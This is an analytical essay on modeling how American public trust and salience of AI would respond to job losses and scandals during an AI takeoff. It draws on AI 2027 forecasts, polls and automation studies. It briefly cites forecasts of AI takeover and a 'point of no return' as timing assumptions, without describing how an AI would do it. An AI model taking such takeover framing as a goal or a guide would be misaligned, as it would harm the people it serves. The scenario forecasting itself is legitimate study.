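Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) provide a fast case in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts as of November 2026. They start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Roughly, this means a company would rather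 rely on the AI alone for research than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecasters' simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

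Suppose the superhuman researcher arrives in July 2027 and politics stops mattering at the end of that year. The second date is a pessimistic assumption. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, though he also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The political window is almost 14 months if the first visible effects are the ballot contests of November 2026, but less than six months if they are the effects of the superhuman researcher itself.

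No regular federal election falls in either window. A law that took two years to pass would come far too late, but the president could issue an emergency order within weeks of a leak or an accident. The writer can therefore leave out ordinary legislation and model only one response to a trust shock, emergency action by the executive. The writer should include distrust from before the takeoff as a starting value, since it may determine how the president interprets the first scandal. If the president would make the same choice at every plausible level of trust, the writer can leave out the emergency response to trust shocks too.

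Because these forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a writer can add a delay caused by public pressure without counting it twice.

### A takeoff of five years or more

In Alexander's most likely scenario, AI becomes able to do 90 percent of knowledge jobs in 2031, more than half of all jobs are automated by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s. He mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's previous timelines, so he might choose earlier dates now, but the scenario is still a useful example of a long takeoff.

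If the window runs from 2031 to 2039, it contains two presidential elections and two midterms. A law that took four years to pass would still have four years to change what developers do. Trust could fall, recover and fall again in that time, and a voter who lost a job in 2033 could help elect the government that regulates AI in 2037. Holding trust fixed for that long would require a very good reason, such as evidence that even the angriest plausible public would fail to get binding constraints on AI.

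In the slow case, the danger is counting the same delay twice. Alexander thinks regulation accounts for most of the chance that AI takes more than three years to spread through knowledge work, and almost all of the chance that it takes more than ten. His dates therefore already include some political resistance. A writer who uses his dates and then adds a delay from public distrust should first estimate how quickly AI would spread if regulators did not slow it.

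A slow takeoff also leaves more time for a disaster. Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that, before the point of no return, an AI-related disaster or near-disaster scares people as much as the September 11 attacks or the first weeks of COVID-19 did. Regulation might follow such an event much faster than it follows a gradual loss of trust, so the writer may need separate lags for emergencies and ordinary politics.

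### When the answer is unclear

Fairly small changes in takeoff speed can reverse the answer. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace by early 2026. They calculated that at that rate the takeoff would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. The presidential election of November 2028 would then fall in the middle of the takeoff instead of almost a year after it.

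Forecasters also disagree about which speed to expect. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and don't show that an automated AI researcher would quickly produce systems that outperform experts in every other field. Progress in those fields might have to wait for data from outside the laboratory. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He argues that a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later.

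A scenario writer can follow the same advice by writing two branches, one in which the takeoff is shorter than the regulatory lag and one in which it isn't. *AI 2027* is a precedent for the format, but its endings diverge at a committee vote that the story doesn't fully explain. It would be better to split the story at a stated difference in speed and use the same rule for trust in both branches, so that the same accident causes the same initial fall in trust. If the public then changes the outcome only in the slower branch, readers can see that this happened because of the extra time, rather than because the writer made voters more persuasive.

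Each branch needs a probability, since readers will otherwise tend to treat the branches as equally likely. It also helps to name an early observation that would favor one of them. For example, if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the slower branch becomes more likely, and the writer should spend more effort on how voters would respond in 2028.

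## Choosing measures and setting starting values

A trust variable that responds to events needs a starting value. In American surveys from late 2025 and 2026, the share of people who trust companies with AI ranges from 15 to about 40 percent, mostly because the pollsters asked different questions. None asked whether people would rely on a company whose conduct they couldn't check. The modeler therefore has to use the closest question available, and should prefer one that a pollster has repeated in the same words.

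### What the main surveys measure

Bentley University and Gallup run a useful annual survey. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. In the same survey, 39 percent think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The weak point is the word "businesses", which covers both a bank with an AI chatbot and the company that trained the chatbot's model, so a person's answer may have nothing to do with AI developers.

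Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) comes closer, because the question covers developing AI as well as using it. In February 2026, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to do both responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. So at most 41 percent had some confidence in the companies, and probably slightly fewer, because some people gave no answer.

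Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, published a far larger survey. YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how people develop and use the technology, compared with 20 percent for the federal government and 43 percent for independent experts. The question is closer to legitimacy than to trust, which may be why the figure is so low. The national sampling error is only 0.6 points, but a large sample can't correct for wording or for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Sponsor bias is less of a worry than usual, because an AI company has no obvious reason to want a low score for AI companies.

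People who distrust the regulator can still want regulation, so a model shouldn't subtract distrust of the regulator from support for regulation. In the Anthropic survey, only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, but 71 percent wanted government involved in developing and regulating it. The same combination appears in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 68 percent said in the summer of 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

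Trust in the people who run the companies is harder to measure. *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (YouGov, 2026) asked Americans on November 13, 2026 about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. That wording suits a model well because it separates the leaders from their products, but one reading of a daily question can't show a trend. For individual executives, *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll of just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. In that poll, 81 percent did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir to act responsibly on AI, and 69 percent did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35 percent. At most 19 percent trusted Karp, so the most and least trusted executives were at least 16 points apart, which gives a rough idea of how much replacing a chief executive could change trust in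 a company's leaders.

Young adults seem more willing than older adults to trust AI but less willing to trust the businesses that use it, so the modeler can't use trust in AI products as a substitute for trust in institutions. YouGov (2026) found in February that 35 percent of Americans trust AI itself at least a fair amount. In July, YouGov found that only 11 percent trust AI to make ethical decisions, compared with 22 percent of adults under 30. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, 20 percent of adults under 30 trust businesses that use AI, compared with 27 percent of the public as a whole.

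### Salience needs its own variable

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In July, interviewers telephoned 1,200 adults, who answered in their own words and could name more than one problem (Gallup, 2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category for the advancement of computers and technology drew 1 percent or less in every month from March to September 2026, and it drew no more than that in the preceding three months (Gallup, 2026). In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent the cost of living and 10 percent immigration.

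One percent of 1,200 people is only 12, and the category fits AI badly. Gallup's coders might file a woman's fear that AI will take her job under unemployment, and a man's complaint that a data center raised his electricity bill under the cost of living. Such coding can't hide very many answers about AI, though. Unemployment drew only 1 percent in September, so even if all those answers were about AI, the total would be about 2 percent.

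Polls from October and November asked different questions from Gallup's, so they can't extend its series, but they don't suggest a jump. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in late October. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) describes a concern that competed with AI that month. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. Cygnal also found that AI was the main influence on only 1 percent of votes. One percent is a reasonable starting value for December.

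About 60 percent of Americans lack confidence in the companies, but about 1 percent regard technology as the country's main problem. A single variable can't represent both facts, so the model needs one for trust and another for salience. A single variable based on the confidence polls would start the model with a public angry enough to make AI the main issue of the 2026 midterms, which it wasn't. If the modeler used Gallup's 1 percent instead, the public would start out contented, and an accident would have to turn people against companies that most of them already distrust. With two variables, an accident can lower trust by three points and raise salience from 1 percent to 15 percent.

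The two quantities also move at different speeds. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell by 4 points in a year. In Gallup's series, the share naming war in the Middle East rose from less than half a percent in February 2026 to 8 percent in April, then fell to 3 percent by July. The share naming immigration rose from 10 to 20 percent between January and February, then fell to 8 percent by May. Larger changes take longer. The share naming any economic problem rose from 22 percent in October 2007 to 86 percent in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

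These episodes give a rough check on *AI 2027*, in which 20 percent of Americans name AI as the top problem after the leak in October 2027. Immigration reached that level in February 2026, so the number is plausible. But immigration started from 10 percent, and politicians had argued about it for decades. In the slowdown ending, AI later tops Gallup's list, which would currently take about 30 percent because the government is the problem Americans name most often.

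Salience can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Between early September and mid-October 2001, the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 39 to 20 percent. The economy had hardly improved, but the September 11 attacks had given people something else to worry about. A war in the middle of a takeoff scenario could reduce the salience of AI in the same way, without changing distrust of the companies.

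### How wording changes the numbers

On the Bentley-Gallup question about harm, 52 percent say AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39 percent say it does more harm than good, and 9 percent say it does more good than harm. Reporting the 39 percent without the 52 percent makes the public sound more hostile than it is, but it would also be a mistake to treat the middle group as content. Some of them may have weighed both sides, and others may not have thought about it. An accident would probably change their answers most easily, so a modeler should record the size of this group instead of splitting it between the two sides.

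In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, the same as Gallup's figure for harm. Another 18 percent expected a positive impact, twice Gallup's figure for good, and 35 percent chose the middle answer. The negative share seems less sensitive to question wording than the positive share, which is a reason to build the variable on it.

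Questions about the speed of AI development show something similar. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent chose "too quickly", 19 percent chose "about the right pace" and 16 percent were not sure. In YouGov's July poll, 63 percent also chose "too quickly", but 24 percent chose the right pace. A January Fox News poll, included in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, had 59 percent for "too quickly" and 33 percent for the right pace, and the answers left almost no room for people who weren't sure. Uncertain people apparently tend to choose "the right pace" when a poll gives them less opportunity to say they don't know.

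Some differences in question wording reverse the result. TechNet (2025), a technology industry group that wants a single national standard for AI, reported that 55 percent of registered voters were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their lives. Four months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good from AI in their daily lives. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in that time. "Optimistic" prompts people to express a hope, "tools" suggests something useful, and the sponsor had an interest in the answer.

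The choice of topic matters even more. In the Annenberg survey, people who expected AI to help medical research outnumbered those who expected it to do harm there by 41 percentage points. For personal privacy and data security, those who expected harm led by 63 points. Annenberg asked about the two topics in different waves, but no plausible shift in opinion over four months would account for a 104-point gap. A general question about AI averages over whatever topics respondents have in mind, so a scandal could change the result just by making people think of privacy instead of medicine.

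The tense of a survey question matters especially in a takeoff model. Gallup's harm question is about what AI does now. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), which the firm asked Americans in November, is about the future. Warnings from executives could make answers about the future much more negative before anything has gone wrong, while answers about the present should depend more on events that have already occurred. A modeler could easily make the mistake of estimating an event's effect on answers to one question and applying it to the other.

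Even when a survey question is clear, a summary can misreport the result. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports in its headline figure that 44 percent of Americans "strongly or somewhat" oppose new data centers in the country. Further down the same page, it reports that 44 percent *strongly* oppose data centers. These might be two polls that happen to agree or an error in the summary, and the only way to find out is to check the original tables.

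### Trends that mislead

The Bentley-Gallup harm figure fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent, then rose to 39 percent over the last year. The latest rise only undid the earlier improvement, so the trend since 2023 is flat. A modeler who looked only at the last year could mistake the rise for the beginning of a backlash and, by extending it, predict 55 percent by 2028.

The overall figure stayed flat because younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good went from 30 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. If this group is about a fifth of all adults, the share among everyone older must have fallen from about 42 percent to about 37 percent over the three years. This matters for elections because older Americans vote more.

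Party figures can mislead unless they are sorted by whether the party holds the White House. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, according to Pew. In 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. The change among Republicans does not show that they had come to trust regulators, because their party had taken the White House in between. The share lacking confidence rose from 54 to 61 percent in the president's party and from 70 to 74 percent in the other party, which fits the overall rise from 62 to 67 percent.

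A model should therefore swap the two parties' figures whenever a scenario changes the president's party. If a Democrat wins in 2028, a sensible first guess for 2029 is that about 61 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans will lack confidence. The national figure would barely move, but the legislators with the most distrustful voters would be Republicans instead of Democrats.

Confidence in companies followed a different pattern. The national share of people who lack confidence was 59 percent in both years, so a model with only a national figure would show no change. But the share fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats. The public alliance between technology executives and one party, which Leicht worried about, could explain this, though two readings can't prove it. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, Republicans' trust in businesses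 fell from 41 to 35 percent between 2025 and 2026, so they are not becoming steadily more trusting. That was the largest drop of any political group, although their trust is still the highest.

The modeler can't check for any of these patterns with one-off polls. Until Anthropic repeats its survey, as it plans to, nobody can tell whether 15 percent is a low point or normal. Annenberg's design is the most informative available because the same 1,241 people answered in both early spring and summer of 2026. The share expecting a negative impact from AI fell from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The share opposing new data centers in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, far too much to be chance, with increases of 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats.

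Opposition to data centers, a specific and local issue, grew quickly while general attitudes toward AI did not change. A modeler who tracked only general attitudes would have missed the shift in opinion that came before the November ballot contests. It seems worth modeling opposition to data centers as a separate quantity, since voters can act on it directly.

### Other countries

These starting values apply to the United States, so a scenario in which other governments matter needs separate ones. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain have an unfavorable view of AI companies. That is close to the American figure for lack of confidence, though the questions differ. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.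 Both industries still operate legally in Britain, so AI companies could lose much more public support without going out of business.

Views of AI are more favorable across the 24 country samples that Flanders and Nungsari analyzed. In provisional World Values Survey data, 40,960 people judged whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari sorted them into 11 groups by their values, leaving out attitudes to AI, and the share with a favorable view ranged from 49 to 62 percent. Even the most skeptical group was about evenly split, while only 9 percent of Americans see more good than harm. Some of that gap must come from the wording of the questions, so not all of it reflects a difference between countries.

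For a country with no good AI polls, a modeler could use general optimism about science and technology to guess whether trust starts above or below the average. This optimism was the strongest predictor of a favorable view of AI across the whole sample and among the leading predictors in every country. It isn't reliable everywhere, because the most favorable group of countries was religious and traditional, and its people were not especially optimistic about science.

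Salience also varies between countries. In 2025, Gallup asked its most-important-problem question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that politics came first in only nine of them, including the United States. In a country where the economy comes first, AI layoffs would add to a worry people already have. That might bring a faster political response than in the United States, or it might lead politicians to treat AI as an ordinary jobs problem and leave the developers alone.

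### Starting values for the United States, December 2026

Pew's question is the best source for the starting level of trust in the companies because it mentions development. Pew has only two readings, so the modeler can take the usual speed of change from Bentley-Gallup, which has four. To compare Pew's level with *AI 2027*, the modeler has to convert it to a net figure. If 59 percent lack confidence, at most 41 percent have it, so the net figure is minus 18 or lower. OpenBrain's net approval in July 2027 is minus 35, so the scenario implies a further fall of up to 17 points, if confidence and approval are comparable.

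The range around each value should cover sampling error and any change in opinion since the poll. Sampling error is about 3 or 4 points for a survey of 1,300 people, and trust in businesses moved 4 points in the last year, so the range should be roughly 5 points either way. The harm figure moved twice as fast, so its range is 8 points. These ranges don't cover the effects of question wording, which are much larger. To account for those, the modeler should run the whole model again with a different question, without mixing answers from the two.

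Three rows need more judgment. The upper limit for salience allows for complaints about AI that Gallup counts under other headings. The upper limit for data centers comes from a separate poll, cited by EconoTimes, in which 72 percent opposed having one in their community. The value for company leaders is a guess based on the CNBC poll of young adults, and its range is wide because older people may see them quite differently.

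| Quantity | Starting value | Range | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 54–64% | Pew Research Center |
| Lack confidence in the government to regulate AI | 67% (Republicans 61%, Democrats 74%) | 62–72% | Pew Research Center |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% | 22–32% | Gallup |
| Trust AI companies to make decisions about AI (legitimacy) | 15% | 10–20% | Anthropic |
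| Trust the leaders of AI companies | 30% | 15–40% | Wilkins |
| Think AI does more harm than good | 39% | 31–47% | Gallup |
| Name technology as the most important problem (salience) | 1% | 0.5–3% | Gallup |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 61% | 56–72% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

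## Estimating the response to job loss

Job losses could reduce trust in AI companies in four ways. People who lose their jobs may resent the companies. People who still have jobs may fear that they are next. A large employer's cuts may damage a whole town, including residents who never worked there. And people whose jobs are safe may still object if investors profit while workers are worse off.

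Personal loss can't move a national poll very far on its own. Suppose AI puts 1 percent of the American labor force out of work. That is about 1.7 million people, or 0.6 percent of adults. If 27 percent of them had trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, the same share as in the whole country, and all of those who had trusted businesses stopped, national trust would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. If five friends or relatives of each laid-off worker reacted the same way, the fall would be about 1 point. A much larger effect would have to come through the other three routes.

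### Jobs lost so far

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the layoffs that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the firm's figures. That is 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than a year earlier. Announced cuts as a whole fell by 41 percent, according to the firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023. Even if all those people were still out of work, they would be about 0.13 percent of the labor force, compared with an October unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

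This count could be too low, because a company that stops hiring or lets a team shrink as people leave has no layoffs to announce. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, makes this point about a similar Goldman Sachs count, which reached 208,000 by October. Using modeling that isn't limited to announcements, the bank estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June. Over a year that would be roughly 0.08 percent of the labor force, so both methods give a small number. Goldman also estimates that data centers have raised construction employment 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, but few laid-off graphic designers will get those jobs, which end when the buildings are finished.

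The count could also be too high. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that labor data don't support employers' claims about AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, has suggested that some companies cut jobs to pay for AI, whether or not it can do those jobs. An overcount matters less for a model of trust than for a model of the economy, because a worker who is told that AI made her job unnecessary may well blame AI even if her employer was really short of money. The modeler should therefore track the unemployment that people attribute to AI, which may be higher or lower than the unemployment AI causes.

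Job losses attributed to AI also vary sharply from month to month. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, when consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology companies blamed it. The May record did not make AI more salient in Gallup's monthly polls. But those cuts were only about 0.02 percent of the labor force, so they are a poor test of how people would react to mass layoffs.

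### Fear has run ahead of losses

In this year's Bentley-Gallup survey, 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In September, only 1 percent named unemployment as the country's top problem. These answers are compatible, since people can expect losses that are years away and will mostly affect others. In surveys in the United States and Germany, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

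In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of respondents expecting job losses rose by 6 points between 2025 and 2026, while trust in businesses' use of AI fell by 4. Among adults under 30, the share expecting job losses rose by 13 points and trust fell by 10, from 30 to 20 percent. In both cases, trust fell by about 0.7 points for each point increase in the share expecting job losses. The two results aren't independent, because the national sample includes the young adults. Something else may also have caused both changes, and trust had improved over the previous two years, when expectations of job loss hardly moved. Still, 0.7 is the most direct estimate available of how fear of job loss relates to trust in the businesses that use AI.

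Dividing the fall in trust by actual job losses would greatly overestimate the response to job loss. Trust fell by 4 points in a year when AI-attributed cuts came to about 0.08 percent of the labor force, which gives 50 points of trust for each percentage point of unemployment. At that rate, trust would reach zero before AI had put 1 percent of workers out of a job. The layoffs were too small to have caused most of the fall directly. Warnings, news reports and people's own experience with AI tools are more likely causes, and they could continue to reduce trust in a scenario with no layoffs.

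Poll results also differ on whether fear of job loss is growing. YouGov found in February that 63 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change since September 2025.

### What industrial robots did to voting

Researchers can't yet observe how voters respond to large job losses from AI, but they can observe how voters responded to industrial robots. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 with exposure to robots across 3,108 American counties. It estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added between 2011 and 2015. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure swung toward Donald Trump by 1.3 points more than a county at the 25th percentile.

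That comparison ignores other differences between the counties. After controls for education, race, manufacturing, trade with China and state, the gap falls to about 0.4 points. Local events might also have influenced both robot use and votes, so the researchers made another estimate using each area's industries in 1980, which recent events could not have changed. This gives a gap of about 0.9 points. An estimate using European robot data is much larger in its most demanding form, but too imprecise to rule out zero. Even a small shift can decide a close election, and Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the vote.

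Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each voter's exposure by estimating which jobs that person would probably have had before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. Using current jobs instead would make a former welder who now works as a night guard look safe from robots. According to Bocconi University's summary of the study, support for the radical right was 3.5 percentage points higher among people at the 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, a large gap given that these parties averaged only about 5 percent.

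The European study is probably the better guide to how people will respond to job loss from AI. Anelli and colleagues found that regional averages can hide distress, because automation creates winners and losers in the same place. Goldman sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, whose workers live in many different places. Local economic decline, like that of a factory town, may therefore contribute less to distrust with AI than it did with robots.

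Neither study measured trust in the companies that made the robots. The closest result is that Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The estimates are also per robot, so a modeler would need a separate estimate of how many jobs each robot eliminated before converting them to effects per percentage point of unemployment.

### Telling people about automation

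Survey experiments can isolate the effect of fear, because researchers decide at random who reads about job losses. Baobao Zhang ran three such experiments for the paper "No Rage Against the Machines". Raising awareness of workplace automation neither increased support for policies to prepare workers for it nor reduced opposition to globalization, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

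A different experiment did change opinions. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by the researchers, reports that fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. The results may differ because people respond to the same facts in opposite ways. When Arntz and colleagues gave people scientific information about automation, concern fell overall, but the effect on their policy preferences depended on their existing beliefs. An average effect of zero could therefore result from large changes that cancel out.

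The experiment closest to this question concerns AI and trust in democracy. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, presented AI to some people as replacing jobs and to others as creating them. In nationally representative samples of about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States, those who read about job replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. A survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries showed a similar pattern.

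The fall in willingness to take part in politics complicates the feedback loop. If job fears make people both more distrustful and more passive, trust could fall without producing much pressure for regulation. The experiment compares a gloomy message with a cheerful one, so the cheerful one may account for part of the difference. Reading a short text is also much milder than losing a salary. According to LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo thinks such beliefs can change, for example if people hear that democratic choices can shape AI's future.

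### Whom the displaced blame

If a laid-off worker blames immigrants, their trust in AI companies may not change. *Misattributed blame*, a study of attitudes to globalization, argues that people who lose out economically often misidentify the cause and demand policies that do little for them. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that populist parties encouraged this during earlier waves of automation by directing anger at trade, offshoring and migration. However, Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 poll in which more than a third of unemployed Americans who were able to work named automation as a prime reason they had no job.

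AI companies may find it harder to escape blame than robot makers did. Employers now name AI in layoff announcements, and AI executives have publicly predicted job losses. Borwein and colleagues add that AI also threatens better-paid and better-educated workers, so politicians who attack it directly have a bigger audience.

Their November 2023 survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians suggests that people will blame more than one target. The largest group, 37.5 percent, thought AI would replace workers' skills, lower wages and worsen products while companies profited. Another 33.5 percent thought it would complement workers' skills. Respondents could choose up to three of ten policies. The pessimists were more likely than the optimists to want to tax and regulate AI and to reduce immigration, but less likely to want trade restrictions. Wanting a policy isn't quite the same as blaming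 somebody, and the survey covered the general public rather than people who had lost jobs to AI.

Politicians also influence what people blame for job loss, and so far few of them blame AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analyzed 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work were still less than 1 percent of the total in 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to support adoption and investment, and 21.8 percent were to regulate or restrict AI. The radical left was the clearest supporter of restriction. The radical right, which gained votes from workers exposed to robots, sided with the mainstream right in promoting AI, so Europeans who turn to it after losing a job to AI would currently be supporting a party that promotes AI.

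The direction of blame could change after an election, so a scenario writer should reconsider it whenever the government changes. Opposition parties in the study were more likely than governing parties to describe AI as a threat and to favor regulation, even after the researchers accounted for ideology. The writer should also let job loss reduce trust in the government, since satisfaction with government and trust in democracy fell in the robot study and the AI experiment.

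### Whether compensation would help

History offers some support for the idea that sharing the gains from automation reduces resistance to it. Frey and colleagues report that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14 percent, and that workers rioted against the machines. In twentieth-century America, telephone operators and railroad telegraphers also lost their jobs to automation, but most workers could move into better-paid work, and resistance was milder. The Americans got new jobs, though, so this doesn't show that a monthly payment would have satisfied them.

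Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how much guaranteed income would persuade them to leave their jobs. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. Most would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay typically wanted 70 percent of their salary, compared with 80 percent for those who found the work meaningful in itself. People who thought AI was more likely to take their job asked for somewhat less.

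This partly answers the question about smaller payments that *AI 2040* leaves open, since a tenth of a person's salary would be far less than most people ask for. But the survey offered people a choice, and someone who would happily resign for 80 percent of their pay may be furious if a company dismisses them on the same terms.

Financial compensation may also leave part of workers' grievance unaddressed. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the pay had the most negative view of AI's political effects to begin with. But among workers who expected AI to harm employment and job quality in their industry, the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply for those who valued purpose, community or status. Although these are correlations, they would help explain why, as Jacobs notes, welfare payments have not stopped displaced workers from moving toward populist parties.

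There is little sign of a popular campaign for compensation either. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that workers who worried about technology wanted to slow it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation. Compensation made up only 2.3 percent of the parliamentary proposals that Chueri and Törnberg counted. Modelers who include large government checks in a scenario need to explain who demanded them.

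### A range for the model

No study measures how much trust in AI companies changes for each percentage point of unemployment that people attribute to AI, so the modeler has to estimate this from indirect evidence. Since 79 percent of Americans already expect job losses, at most 21 percent can still change their minds. At 0.7 points of trust for each percent of Americans who do, trust would fall by about 14 points. If all of them had changed their minds by the time AI unemployment reached 3 percentage points, trust would fall by about 5 points per percentage point of unemployment. If it took 7 percentage points, trust would fall by 2 points for each, which seems a reasonable central value. The range should include zero, because people may not blame AI companies and because Pew's measure of confidence in those companies was the same in 2026 as in 2024, despite the growth in AI layoffs.

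The 2008 financial crisis provides an upper limit for salience. Between October 2007 and February 2009, the share of Americans naming an economic problem rose by 64 points, while the unemployment rate rose by about 3.6 points. That is 18 points of salience per point of unemployment, although falling house prices and failing banks caused some of the rise. If only a third of the concern focused on AI, in line with the share of unemployed people who blamed automation in 2014, the figure would be 6. The modeler should count complaints about AI taking jobs toward this figure, even if Gallup would classify them as unemployment.

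| Response | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in trust in AI companies, per percentage point of unemployment attributed to AI | 0 points | 2 points | 5 points |
| Rise in salience of AI, per percentage point of unemployment attributed to AI | 0 points | 6 points | 18 points |
| Share of the fall in trust that remains if displaced workers receive their full former pay | 20% | 60% | 100% |

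The low value in the last row assumes that only the fifth of workers who would refuse 120 percent of their salary stay angry. The high value assumes that payments change nothing, and the central value is just the midpoint.

If AI caused the whole 1 percent rise in unemployment in *AI 2027*, the central estimate implies that salience would rise from 1 to about 7 percent, so the leak would have to account for most of the remaining 13 points.

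The trust estimate includes the fear that layoffs create, so a modeler who adds a separate effect for fear should limit it to fear from other causes, such as executives' warnings. The modeler shouldn't extend the trust estimate beyond a total fall of 14 points, because the evidence doesn't cover a country where a quarter of workers have lost their jobs. It also doesn't show how quickly trust would respond, or whether it would recover when people found new work. The trust figures depend on a correlation between two annual surveys, and the salience figures on one financial crisis and one old poll. If a scenario's outcome changes when the modeler moves from the low to the high values, the response to job loss is too uncertain to support a single forecast, and the writer should show both results.

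## Estimating the response to accidents and scandals

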